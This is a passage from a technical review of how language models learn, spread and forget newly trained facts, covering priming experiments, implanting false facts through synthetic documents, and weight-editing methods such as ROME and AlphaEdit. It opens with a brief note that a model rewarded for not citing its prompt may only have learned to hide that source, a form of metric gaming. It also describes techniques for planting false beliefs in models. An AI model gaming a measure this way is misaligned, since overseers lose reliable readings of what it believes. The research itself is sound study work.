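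Their work also shows how a measure of belief can become unreliable. They rewarded another model for acting on facts in its prompt without naming the prompt as the source, and they used the same criterion to measure belief. The model's scores rose on several tests, but they warn that it may only have learned to stop mentioning the prompt. Any developer who keeps adjusting a training method until it scores well on a fixed set of belief tests could run into the same problem.

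## How one surprising fact spreads into unrelated answers

A model can also answer a question wrongly because a newly learned fact turns up where it doesn't belong. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained a model on a fanciful passage about hurricanes that ended by linking joy to the colour vermilion. Afterwards the model also gave vermilion as the colour of sand, human skin and polluted water, which it described as often a muddy brown, "but it can also be vermilion". They call this priming, a term psychologists use when exposure to one thing influences how a person responds to something related soon afterwards.

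### The Outlandish texts

To find out which texts spread most, Sun and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to produce a set of 1,320 short texts called Outlandish. Each text leads up to one of 12 keywords, three for each of four themes:

- colours: mauve, vermilion, purple;
- places: Guatemala, Tajikistan, Canada;
- jobs: nutritionist, electrician, teacher;
- foods: ramen, haggis, spaghetti.

Every keyword has 110 texts, ten in each of 11 categories. The categories run roughly from plain true facts to randomly scrambled words, with boring stories, invented discoveries, fantasies and articles that contradict common knowledge in between. In one boring story, a visitor to an art gallery hears that the artist is from Tajikistan. In one of the false articles, a compass needle points toward the nearest haggis.

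They trained on one Outlandish text at a time. While the model was learning from ordinary Alpaca instructions in batches of eight, they replaced one example in each batch with the same text for 20 batches in a row. They then restarted from the original model with the next text, so a full experiment took 1,320 separate runs.

Two scores compare the keyword's probability before and after training. The memorisation score uses the text's own wording up to the keyword:

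memorisation = P_after(keyword | own text) / P_before(keyword | own text)

The priming score uses unrelated openings on the same theme, such as "The color of sand typically is", and averages the ratio over all of them:

priming = average over openings T of [ P_after(keyword | T) / P_before(keyword | T) ]

A priming score of 1 means the training made no difference on average, and a score of 100 means the keyword became a hundred times as likely.

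### Surprise before training predicts the spread

Sun and colleagues compared eight measurements they could make before training, including the text's length, its readability and the model's loss on the whole text. The best predictor of priming was the probability the model gave to the keyword in its own text. The lower this probability, the more the keyword spread. Texts whose keyword had a probability above roughly one in a thousand caused very little priming, while those below it caused a good deal.

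The pattern held in two sizes of PaLM 2, in Gemma 2B and in Llama 7B, and when the surrounding training text was Wikipedia. Three presentations of the text were enough to produce it, even when they were spaced 20 batches apart. When the researchers trained a model on two texts with different themes at once, each spread as much as it had alone. However, a text about a colour had much less effect on answers about countries or jobs.

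A fact can have a low keyword probability without being strange. The remark about the artist from Tajikistan contradicts nothing and is easy to believe, but an artist could come from any country. If a model divided the probability equally among 200 countries, each would get one in 200, and it presumably gives Tajikistan much less than that. The name of a new employee or product would nearly always fall below one in a thousand. The measure therefore groups together facts that fit badly, facts that contradict something and facts that are merely arbitrary, so a developer who used the threshold as a warning would be warned about most specific facts.

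An earlier study by some of the same researchers is only partly consistent with this result. In *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024) used five false stories, one of which said that mammals came to Earth from Uranus 79 million years ago. The model then gave 79 for how fast mammals run and how far they travel. Ordinary sentences containing the same keywords caused much less of this, which fits the later result. But so did scrambled versions of the false stories, where the keywords should be at least as hard to predict. Five stories are too few to settle the matter, but they suggest that a surprising word may spread further when the text around it makes some sense.

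In the same experiments, the model remembered the false stories for longer than the ordinary sentences, in some cases for more than 10,000 further training steps. On a simple version of the schema idea, the ordinary sentences should have lasted longer. The result is closer to people's good memory for odd events, such as a film of someone squeezing cheese.

### How much of the result comes from the score

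Ratios of final to initial probability are unreliable for comparing keywords because they can grow much larger for words that start out rare. If "purple" starts with a probability of 1 in 50, it can become at most 50 times as likely, while "vermilion", starting at 1 in 100,000, can become up to 100,000 times as likely.

The average can also mislead. Suppose training raises the probability of "vermilion" from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000 in answers about sand, and from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 in answers about polluted water. The ratios are 1,000 and 10, so the priming score, which is their average, is 505. Sand accounts for almost all of that score, but users would see the wrong answer far more often when asking about water.

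This probably makes the score exaggerate the size of the effect, but it can't explain why surprising texts prime more than unsurprising ones with the same keyword. All 110 vermilion texts use the same openings and start from the same model, so their ratios have the same denominator and their scores can differ only because of the probabilities after training. Sun and colleagues plotted the 12 keywords separately, and the relationship appears within the individual plots. They also let the model write ten tokens after each opening and counted how often the keyword appeared, which gave similar results without using a ratio.

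The memorisation score is more of a problem because its denominator, the keyword's earlier probability, is also the predictor. If the model learns every text almost perfectly, the numerator is always close to 1, so the score is roughly 1 divided by that earlier probability. A surprising text then gets a high memorisation score however the model learned it.

### The same text in the prompt

Sun and colleagues also put each of the 1,320 texts in the prompt without training the model on it. They introduced each text as a strange new story that was true and had many strange consequences. The keyword's probability then predicted priming much less well, although the relationship was still somewhat visible for a few keywords, such as "electrician".

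A weaker relationship doesn't necessarily mean less spread, since text in a prompt could influence other answers whether or not its keyword was surprising. Words in a prompt can leak into answers. In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (2024), GPT-4o completed a sentence about the job of a man who likes yellow with "school bus driver", and instruction-tuned models leaked more than models without that tuning. The effect also differs between models. *Emergent Inference-Time Semantic Contamination via In-Context Priming* (2026) put numbers in the prompt, including some that extremists use as symbols, and asked for a list of dinner guests. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose much the same kinds of guest whatever the numbers were, while Claude Opus 4.6 shifted towards authoritarian and morally complex figures.

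### What remains unexplained

Surprising texts may cause more priming because a model has to change more to learn them. Raising a word's probability to near certainty takes a larger change from 1 in 100,000 than from 1 in 10, and the extra change might affect other answers. This is consistent with PaLM 2, in which memorisation and priming rose together over the first five training steps. They did not rise together in Llama and Gemma, even though the keyword's earlier probability also predicted priming in those models.

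Architecture alone can't explain the difference. FLAN, an instruction-tuned model with the same architecture as PaLM 2, also differed significantly from it in how closely the two scores were related. Sun and colleagues write that "the mechanism still eludes us".

One possible explanation is the common shift in stored representations that Palit and colleagues identified as a cause of hidden facts. When the only new fact comes from a single text repeated 20 times, no other answers cancel the shift, so anything resembling a statement about a colour could move towards vermilion. This would explain why colours are affected more than countries, but not why Llama and Gemma behave differently from PaLM 2.

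*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* studies a related error, in which a model answers one question with facts from the answer it learned for another. It traces how each training step changes the probability of other responses, and suggests that this influence might explain the error.

The keyword's probability may also be too crude a measure. Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, point out that a model can give a word a low probability either because it is uncertain and spreads probability across many words, or because it is confident in a different word. They fine-tuned models on mathematics and ignored the tokens that ranked in the lowest 15% for both probability and entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread. This nearly eliminated the usual loss of general ability, so most of that loss seems to come from training on tokens that conflict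 with the model's confident predictions.

Diao and colleagues measured forgetting, not priming, and Sun and colleagues found that entropy alone predicted priming less well than probability did. Entropy and probability together might still predict priming better than either alone. Using both would distinguish the text about the artist from Tajikistan, where a model has no strong prediction for the country, from another Outlandish text in which ripe bananas are vermilion, where a model strongly predicts yellow.

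### Two ways to reduce the spread

If a surprising keyword causes priming, making the keyword less surprising should reduce the priming. Sun and colleagues tested this by asking Gemini to rewrite texts with "stepping stones", related words that lead up to the keyword. In the rewritten banana text, the fruit is not its usual yellow but a bright red-orange, more accurately described as vermilion. The preceding words make "vermilion" much more likely by the time the model reaches it.

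They applied this to the four texts per keyword that had caused the most priming, 48 in all. The median priming score fell by 75% in PaLM 2 and by about 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original texts. Texts chosen for their extreme scores might score lower on a second attempt anyway, but two other kinds of rewriting, rearranged paraphrases and texts that spelled out the consequences of the claim, reduced priming less. This is the best evidence that the surprise causes the spread rather than just accompanying it.

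The rewritten text may not spread less overall, because much of the surprise now falls on "red-orange" and the priming score counts only "vermilion". A model that started describing sand as red-orange would still get a good score. Sun and colleagues suggest extending the measure to synonyms and related terms, which would show whether the rewriting removes the spread or just moves it to other words.

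The other remedy changes the weights after training. The researchers compared each weight with its value 20 steps earlier and restored the 8% that had changed most. They discovered this method by accident. As they had expected, keeping only the largest 15% of the changes preserved both memorisation and priming, but keeping only the next-largest 15% reduced priming. They then tried discarding just the largest changes. Discarding 4% had only a mild effect, while discarding 8% sharply lowered priming without worsening the model's predictions on Wikipedia text.

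| Remedy | PaLM 2 | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepping-stone rewriting | 75% | about 50% | about 50% |
| Discarding the largest 8% of changes | 96% | about 70% | about 50% |

The table gives the median reduction in the priming score. If vermilion had become 200 times as likely, a 96% cut would leave it 8 times as likely, but a 50% cut would leave it 100 times as likely. The Gemma and Llama figures come from only four of the 12 keywords.

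Sun and colleagues report that memorisation stayed largely intact after they discarded the changes, but their score can change little even when a fair amount is lost. If a keyword's probability rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 2, it scores 50,000. If discarding the changes then halves that probability, the keyword still scores 25,000. The two scores look almost the same on the paper's logarithmic scale, although the model may no longer give the keyword as its first choice.

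In the 2024 experiments, Sun and colleagues removed the largest 20% of the changes that a false story had made to the model, and it could no longer predict any of the story's keywords. The models, texts and amounts of training were different, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable, but removing enough to stop the spread may take only slightly less than removing the fact itself.

Large parameter changes seem unnecessary for facts the model learned in pretraining. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned models on factual questions, then restored the parameters that had changed most to their pretrained values. They could undo up to 90% of the updates without lowering accuracy, and with some training sets accuracy rose by more than 10%. The pretrained weights already hold many of those facts, so restoring old values can help the model recall them. This wouldn't work for a new fact, because the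 pretrained weights don't contain it.

### When a model trains on thousands of documents

A developer who implants a fact with synthetic documents repeats it far more than 20 times, and the spread then shows up in ordinary conversation. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on documents that falsely said Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had done very well in trials and won unanimous approval. When asked what to consider in choosing a career in healthcare policy, the model brought up Relyvrio. The researchers counted any mention of the drug, true or false, so they measured how readily the subject comes up, not whether the model believes the claim.

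Mixing in an equal number of ordinary web pages made such mentions less frequent. Putting a short marker before each synthetic document and excluding the marker from the training loss reduced them further. The model then learned to bring up the subject mainly after the marker, which never appears in normal use. It still mentioned the subject somewhat more often than the original model did.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found the same kind of spread inside models. They ran the original and the fine-tuned model on the first few tokens of random web text and averaged the difference in their internal activity. When they added a multiple of this difference to the activity of a model trained on false baking advice and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it gave a method for baking a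 cake. They studied 33 fine-tuned models, 20 of them trained on false facts. Another language model, given these differences and allowed five questions, identified the general topic or aim of the training for 91% of the 33 models.

They attribute the trace to overfitting. Every training document is about the same subject, so a model can lower its loss by keeping that subject constantly active. When they replaced this part of the activity with the original model's, the fine-tuned models predicted their training documents less well, and two of the three they tested predicted ordinary web text better. Adding one web page for every ten synthetic documents weakened the trace considerably. It almost eliminated the trace in the smallest Llama model, but that model also learned the false facts less well.

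## Editing single facts in the weights

Knowledge editing is meant to store a new fact in a few weight matrices while disturbing as little else as possible. Kaplan and colleagues explained forgetting by picturing a model's memory as a matrix of keys and answers. The best-known editing methods treat a real layer as a matrix of this kind and write to it.

### Finding the key and the value

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced rank-one model editing, or ROME. They first looked for where GPT-2 XL recalls a fact. They ran the model on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", then again with noise added to the subject's name. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one internal state to its original value. Over 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points.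 Restoring the layer 15 state at the last token of the name recovered 8.7 of those points. At this position, feed-forward layers contributed much more than attention.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" concludes that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network store facts as key-value pairs. To edit a fact, the paper's method, ROME, computes a new key k\* for the subject and a new value v\* for its properties. The key is the layer's average activity at the last token of the subject's name when the name follows each of 50 random openings. To find the value, ROME keeps the weights fixed and adjusts only the layer's output vector until the rest of the network produces the new answer. A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "[subject] is a" close to the original ones.

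### The rank-one update

The layer's weight matrix W now has to return v\* for k\* while still returning roughly the old values for the old keys. ROME's solution is

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The intended change is v\* − Wk\*. The edit adds all of this change to the output for the new key k\*. For any other key k, it adds the change multiplied by (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*.

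The matrix C is the covariance of the old keys (strictly, KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the keys). It is large in directions where the old keys have large components, so multiplying by its inverse shifts the update towards directions where their components are small. Nobody has a list of a model's keys, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from the layer's activity on Wikipedia text.

Suppose a layer has two inputs and one stored key, (1, 0), and the new key is (0.6, 0.8). Both keys have length 1, and their dot product is 0.6. A plain update, which ignores C, changes the stored key's output by 0.6 of the change intended for the new key. If old keys use the first direction nine times as heavily as the second, C has 9 and 1 on its diagonal. C⁻¹k\* is then about (0.07, 0.8), and the stored key's output changes by only about 0.1 of the intended change.

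### Many facts at once

ROME writes one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands with a method called MEMIT. The new keys form the columns of a matrix K₁, the intended changes form the columns of R, and the update is

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

C₀ is the average of kkᵀ over a sample of old keys, multiplied by a number, typically 15,000, that sets how much old facts count relative to new ones. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that ROME and MEMIT have the same goal, except that ROME stores the new fact exactly while MEMIT allows small errors in the new facts.

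MEMIT also spreads the edit over several layers, six in GPT-J. The first supplies a sixth of the required change, the next a fifth of what remains, and so on. MEMIT recomputes the keys after each step because changing one layer alters the input to the next.

After 10,000 true facts were written into its weights at once, GPT-J answered 96.7% of the edited questions and 89.7% of their paraphrases correctly. Its accuracy on unrelated questions fell only from 27.0% to 26.6%. When 10,000 edits were instead made one after another with ROME, it answered 21.0% of the edited questions and 0.9% of the unrelated ones correctly.

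### Projecting away from stored keys

MEMIT still trades old facts against new ones. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to remove the trade-off by writing only in directions at right angles to every stored key, which mathematicians call the null space. They estimated the stored keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts and computed a projection matrix P that deletes the part of any vector lying in the directions those keys use. The update becomes

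Δ = R K₁ᵀP (K_pK_pᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

K_p holds the keys of earlier edits, which the method also tries to protect, and the identity matrix I discourages large changes.

In the two-input example, P sets the first coordinate to zero, so the new key becomes (0, 0.8). The update has to be larger to produce the whole intended change through this shorter vector. The values in the table don't account for the penalty on large changes.

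| Update | Direction of the write | Share reaching the stored key | Size of the weight change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 1 |
| ROME, with 9 and 1 in C | (0.10, 1.18) | 0.10 | 1.18 |
| Projected | (0, 1.25) | 0 | 1.25 |

The projected change needed to store a fact grows quickly as the new key gets closer to a stored one. For (0.995, 0.1), it would have to be ten times as large as the plain change. AlphaEdit's penalty prevents such large changes, so the method would store the fact only partly. If (0, 1) were also a stored key, no free direction would remain and the projected change would be zero. Any change that stored the new fact would then alter at least one old output, as Bindra and Panwar proved for combinations of familiar inputs.

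*BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) points out that stored keys in real layers typically use every direction at least slightly, so there is no true null space. AlphaEdit therefore treats directions with very little activity (eigenvalues below 0.01) as free. In the example, an old key of (0.995, 0.1) would count as (1, 0), and a projected edit would move the old key's output by 0.125 of the intended change. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) adds that the projection comes from a finite sample of keys, so it can also miss directions that other facts use.

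One such leak does little harm, but leaks accumulate. Across 2,000 edits to Llama 3, Liu and colleagues found that AlphaEdit often disturbed old outputs more than MEMIT did. In Fang and colleagues' own results, 2,000 AlphaEdit edits lowered the same model's score on facts about subjects similar to the edited ones from 89.5% to 67.9%, though MEMIT lowered it further, to 51.6%.

### Long sequences of edits

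Developers who correct a model's errors as they learn of them have to apply edits one after another. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that as edits made with ROME and MEMIT accumulated, the model's knowledge of facts about similar subjects deteriorated steadily, and eventually the model collapsed.

BetaEdit is designed to postpone the collapse. It restores a penalty for disturbing old keys, adds the keys of earlier edits to the protected set, and recomputes the projection every 1,000 edits. *EvoEdit* (2025) updates the projection after every edit. Protecting earlier edits also helps preserve general ability, because otherwise edits with overlapping keys keep pushing the weights in the same directions. Liu and colleagues proved that this protection reduces the total weight change, provided the edits don't conflict.

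The table shows how often Llama 3 gave the new answer after it was edited one fact at a time. All three methods took earlier edits into account.

| Method | 300 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 99.3% | 87.1% | 0% |
| AlphaEdit | 97.3% | 0% | 0% |
| BetaEdit | 96.8% | 89.0% | 73.2% |

BetaEdit's result is a clear improvement, and the model's score on a broad knowledge test stayed close to its earlier level. But after 10,000 edits the model answered only 10.2% of questions about unedited facts correctly, down from 21.8% before editing. The collapse also depends on the model, since AlphaEdit still worked 82.6% of the time on GPT-J after 10,000 edits.

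Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed the original results for 2,000 edits in batches of 100. After 5,000 edits, all four models they tested preferred the new answer to the old one only about half the time, no better than chance. After 10,000 edits, GPT-J again preferred the new answer 97.8% of the time. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether this recovery is real, and the measurements at 5,000 edits may be faulty. Llama 3's general knowledge score fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 by 10,000 edits, and this decline seems more reliable because it continued over many measurements. AlphaEdit also failed on Phi-3 and Gemma 2 from the start, perhaps because their layers are built differently. Gemma 2, for example, rescales the output of each feed-forward layer, which may distort the value an edit has written.

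Liu and colleagues acknowledge that BetaEdit struggles with several edits about one subject. This weakness matters for teaching a model about a new subject. BetaEdit and similar methods take the key from the subject's name, so "Bergadena is in Greece" and "Bergadena's mayor is a woman" have nearly the same key. Liu and colleagues also tried taking the key from the last token of the prompt, which is often a common word such as "is". The keys then overlapped heavily, and 2,000 edits were enough to ruin all three models they tested.

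### Scores under realistic testing

Even a single edit often works less well than the usual scores suggest. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used six methods to correct Llama 2's wrong answers to real questions, starting from a fresh copy of the model each time. On average, the edited models answered 38.5% of the questions correctly, compared with about 96% on standard tests. Results ranged from 1.2% for GRACE, which stores edits in a separate memory, to 61.1% for a form of fine-tuning. ROME scored 58.5%.

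Standard tests of edited models use teacher forcing, which feeds the model the correct answer word by word and checks only whether it predicts each next word. They also ignore anything the model would write after the answer. One edited model correctly gave "April 1st" as the date of April Fools' Day but then wrote that it "ends at noon on April 2nd". In Llama 3, ROME scored 95.4% when the researchers cut each answer to the expected length, and 47.8% when they let the model finish. Some of this drop comes from the model rambling after it has given the correct fact, but a user would still see a bad answer.

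After 1,000 edits in a row, the average success rate was about 10%, and ROME's was 0.1%. Fine-tuning again did best, at about 40%, but it badly damaged the models' answers to unrelated questions.

Newer methods do better, but they still score lower when the model writes its own answers than with teacher forcing. In *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, Jung, Son and Lim (2026) edited Llama 3.1 one fact at a time. AlphaEdit scored 91.2% with teacher forcing but 60.4% when the model wrote its own answers. The paper's own method, GLIME, scored 83.0% on the second test. It combines a projection with rehearsal of earlier edits and training on general examples of better and worse responses.

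Questions that required combining an edited fact with others were much harder. GLIME got 18.4% of them right and AlphaEdit 7.9%. When Jung and colleagues left out the training on general responses, GLIME's score on direct questions hardly changed, but its score on multiple-choice questions about the edited facts fell from 63.3% to 1.4%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the model must have been consistently choosing a wrong option, such as the old answer, or failing to answer in the required form.

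*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) reports that models edited with AlphaEdit scored 96.4% on a test where a high score is good and 93.0% on a companion test where a high score indicates hallucination. An edit can therefore make an answer more likely almost regardless of the question.

### Consequences that do not follow

If the musician Prince had another brother, several other facts would change. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call these changes ripple effects and built a benchmark, RippleEdits, to test for them. They counted only edits that had worked and test questions that the model could answer before the edit. The examples below follow from an edit that gives Prince a brother called Nicholas Carminowe. The scores are for ROME on GPT-2 XL, averaged over three sets of facts, except where noted in the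 table.

| What the test checks | Example | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences | Carminowe's sibling is Prince | 26.5% |
| Facts about the new answer | The profession of Prince's sibling | 37.9% |
| Facts that lead to the subject | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records | 37.7% |
| Other names for the subject | The sibling of Prince Roger Nelson | At least 86.8% for every model and method |
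| Unrelated facts about the subject | Prince's mother is still the same | 37.6% |

A sixth test checks that Prince keeps his existing siblings, and scores on it varied widely.

The way an edit works probably explains this pattern. ROME changes what a layer returns at the last token of "Prince". A question about the founder of Paisley Park Records doesn't contain that name, and the model may identify the founder only after the edited layer. A question about Carminowe uses a different key. Meng and colleagues note that ROME's edits work in only one direction. Prince's mother is a different case, because the value for "Prince" also carries his other properties, and replacing it can damage them even if the facts about everyone else stay intact.

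In a sample of 200 failures with ROME on LLaMA, the model kept its original answer in only about a fifth of cases and otherwise declined to answer or produced something wrong or irrelevant. Logical consequences were also harder to get right for facts about popular subjects, which have many more connections to other facts. On GPT-J, ROME scored 5.5% on the consequences of these facts, compared with 53.8% for randomly chosen facts.

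Putting "Imagine that" and the new fact in the prompt worked better, scoring 29 points higher than ROME on LLaMA. The same model can draw many of the conclusions when the fact is in the prompt, so at least part of the problem lies in how the edit stores the fact.

### Are surprising facts harder to edit?

In *How Well Can Knowledge Edit Methods Edit Perplexing Knowledge?*, Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024) tested whether a fact that fits badly is harder to write into the weights. They compare such resistance to the effect of schemas in people. They measured how "perplexing" a fact is by the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the new answer before the edit, and how badly the edit failed by the same quantity after it. The table gives the correlation between the two for 2,000 false facts from CounterFact.

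| Model | Fine-tuning | Low-rank adapter | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| GPT-J | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

All the correlations are positive and statistically significant, but those for ROME and MEMIT on GPT-J, the largest model, are negligible. A correlation of 0.08 accounts for less than 1% of the variation. These methods keep adjusting the value until the model gives the new answer, which may be enough to overcome a low starting probability. More surprising facts might then require larger changes to the weights and cause more side effects, which Ge and colleagues didn't measure.

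They also compared changes at two levels of a hierarchy. A specific change might turn the British Shorthair, a breed of cat, into a breed of dog, while a general one might turn all cats into plants. Surprise was higher for the general changes. The correlation between surprise and failure was much stronger here for fine-tuning and adapters, mostly above 0.75, but it again disappeared for ROME and MEMIT on GPT-J.

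*KnowledgeSmith* (2025) found a similar pattern with MEND, a method that trains a second network to produce the edits. Specific facts were usually easier to change than general ones. With one training example in biology, accuracy was 42.1% for the most specific facts and 35.2% for the most general. More facts depend on a general fact, so the difference could reflect either poor fit or the number of contradictions.

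As in Sun and colleagues' work on priming, a low starting probability doesn't distinguish a fact that conflicts with the model's knowledge from one that is merely arbitrary. A high probability can also mislead, because a fact can fit its context before the model has learned it. *Improving Atomic-Fact Recall via Focused Views in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) studied edits that store a whole passage. Facts late in a passage looked easy to learn because the preceding text made them plausible, even after the researchers shuffled the sentences. Without that text, the edited models had trouble recalling them.

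### Why an isolated fact stays unconnected

In the two-input example, the projected update protects whatever the model stores under (1, 0). This is useful if that is the location of Milan, but if it is a fact that should change along with the new one, the projection blocks that change too. The projection depends only on the directions of the keys, which don't show which facts follow from which.

Letting the edit spread is not reliable either. A plain update would pass on 0.6 of the change that makes the model say "Greece", but the right consequence might be that people in the town speak Greek. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) found that consequences were more likely to follow when the edited fact and the related fact had similar gradients, meaning that learning either would change the weights in similar ways. *ChainEdit* (2025) describes other work in which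 facts with similar representations were also more exposed to unwanted changes. Shared weights therefore seem to make both correct consequences and unwanted changes more likely. A direct test would compare ripple effects for the same edits with and without the projection.

When a new fact contradicts an old one, isolating the edit also leaves the old answer recoverable. If an edit moves Milan to Greece but the model retains the facts that Milan is in Lombardy and Lombardy is in Italy, it can still infer the old answer in two steps. *ThinkEval* (2025) counts an edit as deep only if the model can't recover the old fact through a chain of reasoning up to a chosen length. A deep edit to a well-connected fact has to change many other facts, which the projection is meant to prevent. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) argues that ROME and MEMIT leave the old fact in place and override it by drawing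 excessive attention to the edited subject.

When a fact is new rather than contradictory, schema research suggests that a better target for the edit is a value similar to those the model already has for related things. McClelland's network learned about the trout by linking it to its existing representation of fish, so it could infer that a trout has gills. ROME only looks for a value that makes the model output "Greece" for Bergadena, and nothing requires that value to resemble the values for known Greek towns. If the value did resemble them, the model might also give the right language and currency without further edits. The distinctive facts about Bergadena would still need separate learning, as the sparrowhawk's did.

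In complementary learning systems theory, the hippocampus keeps similar events apart, and replay then gradually connects each new memory with older knowledge. AlphaEdit resembles the first stage because it gives a new fact a direction of its own, but an edit has no second stage. Training on synthetic documents, as Slocum and colleagues did, comes closer to that second stage because the documents spell out many consequences of a claim. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) takes a similar approach, embedding new facts in stories and training the model on questions that combine those facts with what it already knows.

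## Learning new facts while keeping the old ones

Editing methods such as AlphaEdit try to protect old facts by choosing the directions in which to change a weight matrix. Developers who train a model on a whole set of facts can also include old material in the training, penalise changes in the model's answers, restrict which weights may change, or leave the weights unchanged and store the new facts elsewhere.

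### Rehearsing old material

Complementary learning systems theory suggests mixing old examples into new training. But a developer can't repeat all of pretraining for every update, and a brain hardly has time to replay everything it knows. When McClelland and colleagues taught their network about the sparrowhawk, rehearsing mainly the other birds was enough. That network knew only eight species, however, and they did not find a similar benefit with more complex data.

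Saxena, Shobe and McNaughton (2022), in *Learning in deep neural networks and brains with similarity-weighted interleaved learning*, showed that the idea works with images. They trained a network to recognise eight kinds of clothing and footwear, then taught it to recognise boots. To measure similarity, they averaged the activity that each class produced in a late layer and computed the cosine similarity between that average and the one for boots. Sneakers and sandals were the most similar, and the network forgot them fastest when it trained on boots alone. The researchers then chose old images for rehearsal in proportion to their similarity to boots. The table shows the share of test images the network recognised afterwards.

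| Training images | Images per pass | Boots | Sneakers and sandals | Other old classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boots only | 6,000 | 100% | 1% | 3% |
| All classes in full | 54,000 | 93% | 88% | 84% |
| Boots, with equal numbers from each old class | 350 | 93% | 79% | 80% |
| Boots, with old classes weighted by similarity | 350 | 94% | 91% | 84% |

The two small training sets contained the same number of boots, so the 12-point difference on sneakers and sandals comes from the choice of old images. The network reached its final accuracy on boots with about 77 times fewer image presentations under similarity weighting than under full rehearsal. The method also worked in a 19-layer network already trained on 90 classes of photographs.

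Facts are harder to rehearse than classes. All sneakers have the same label, so a few of them can stand in for the rest, but rehearsing "Milan is in Italy" doesn't help a model recall where Salzburg is. Chen, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested rehearsal on facts in *Continual Memorization of Factoids in Language Models*. They trained Llama 3 8B on 2,000 unfamiliar facts until it could recall all of them, then trained it on other data. When the second set also consisted of unfamiliar facts, recall of the first set fell sharply. In the hardest case, where the first set consisted of pairs of random eight-character codes, recall dropped to 13.5%. Rehearsing 10% of the old pairs raised it only to 41.6%.

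Mixing in text that contained none of the old facts worked better. Chen and colleagues tried random word sequences and general text like that used in pretraining. The table shows recall of the first set of facts, averaged over several second sets.

| What they mixed in | Random codes | Obscure facts | Trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.5% | 47.0% | 39.8% |
| Random words, while teaching the first set | 28.8% | 53.7% | 51.0% |
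| Random words, while teaching the second set | 2.1% | 31.2% | 22.3% |
| General text, while teaching the second set | 27.8% | 86.4% | 90.6% |
| Random words with the first set, general text with the second | 53.2% | 84.9% | 88.9% |

To explain this, they consider a single training step. If g_old is the gradient of the loss on the old facts, g_new is the gradient on the new data and η is the learning rate, then

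change in the old loss ≈ −η (g_old · g_new)

The old loss rises when the two gradients oppose each other, and general text could turn the combined gradient so that they do so less. This intuition is useful but incomplete. When the second stage begins, the model has learned the old facts almost perfectly, so g_old is close to zero and the formula predicts almost no increase in the old loss.

Another of their results suggests that much of the loss was a failure to recall facts the model still stored. When the second stage taught skills such as maths or coding instead of facts, rehearsing a tenth of the old facts raised recall from 40.1% to 83.9%. The other nine-tenths were not rehearsed, so the model must have kept many of the facts it had seemed to forget. General text might help in the same way, by stopping the model from adapting too narrowly to the second set.

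The mixed runs used two extra examples for every fact, which makes training longer. The benefit depends on the model. Mistral 7B forgot little of its trivia without mixing, and mixing lowered its recall slightly, from 83.2% to 80.5%. The model had learned the old facts in the previous round of fine-tuning, and such facts may be easier to disturb than facts from pretraining.

### Keeping the model's outputs steady

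Kaplan and colleagues tried to protect facts from pretraining with self-distillation, which penalises a model for moving away from the outputs of an earlier copy of itself. They first trained the model for one epoch on known facts, so that it learned the question format, and froze a copy as the "teacher". They then trained the model on known and unknown facts together with the loss

loss = −log p(correct token) + λ τ² KL(q_τ ‖ p_τ)

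Here p is the model's distribution over the next token and q is the teacher's. KL(q ‖ p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ q(y) log(q(y)/p(y)), which is zero when p and q are the same. A temperature τ below 1 sharpens both distributions, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They used λ = 1 and τ = 0.5.

In the main experiment, self-distillation cut the loss of known facts from 15 points to about 2. Penalties on the weights reduced it much less, even at their best settings.

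| Method | Known facts still correct | New facts learned |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Weight decay (shrinks all weights) | 80.4% | 90.9% |
| Penalty on distance from earlier weights | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |

Elastic weight consolidation places a heavier penalty on changing weights that matter more for old material. With a much stronger penalty, the model kept 86.9% of the known facts but learned only 44.4% of the new ones.

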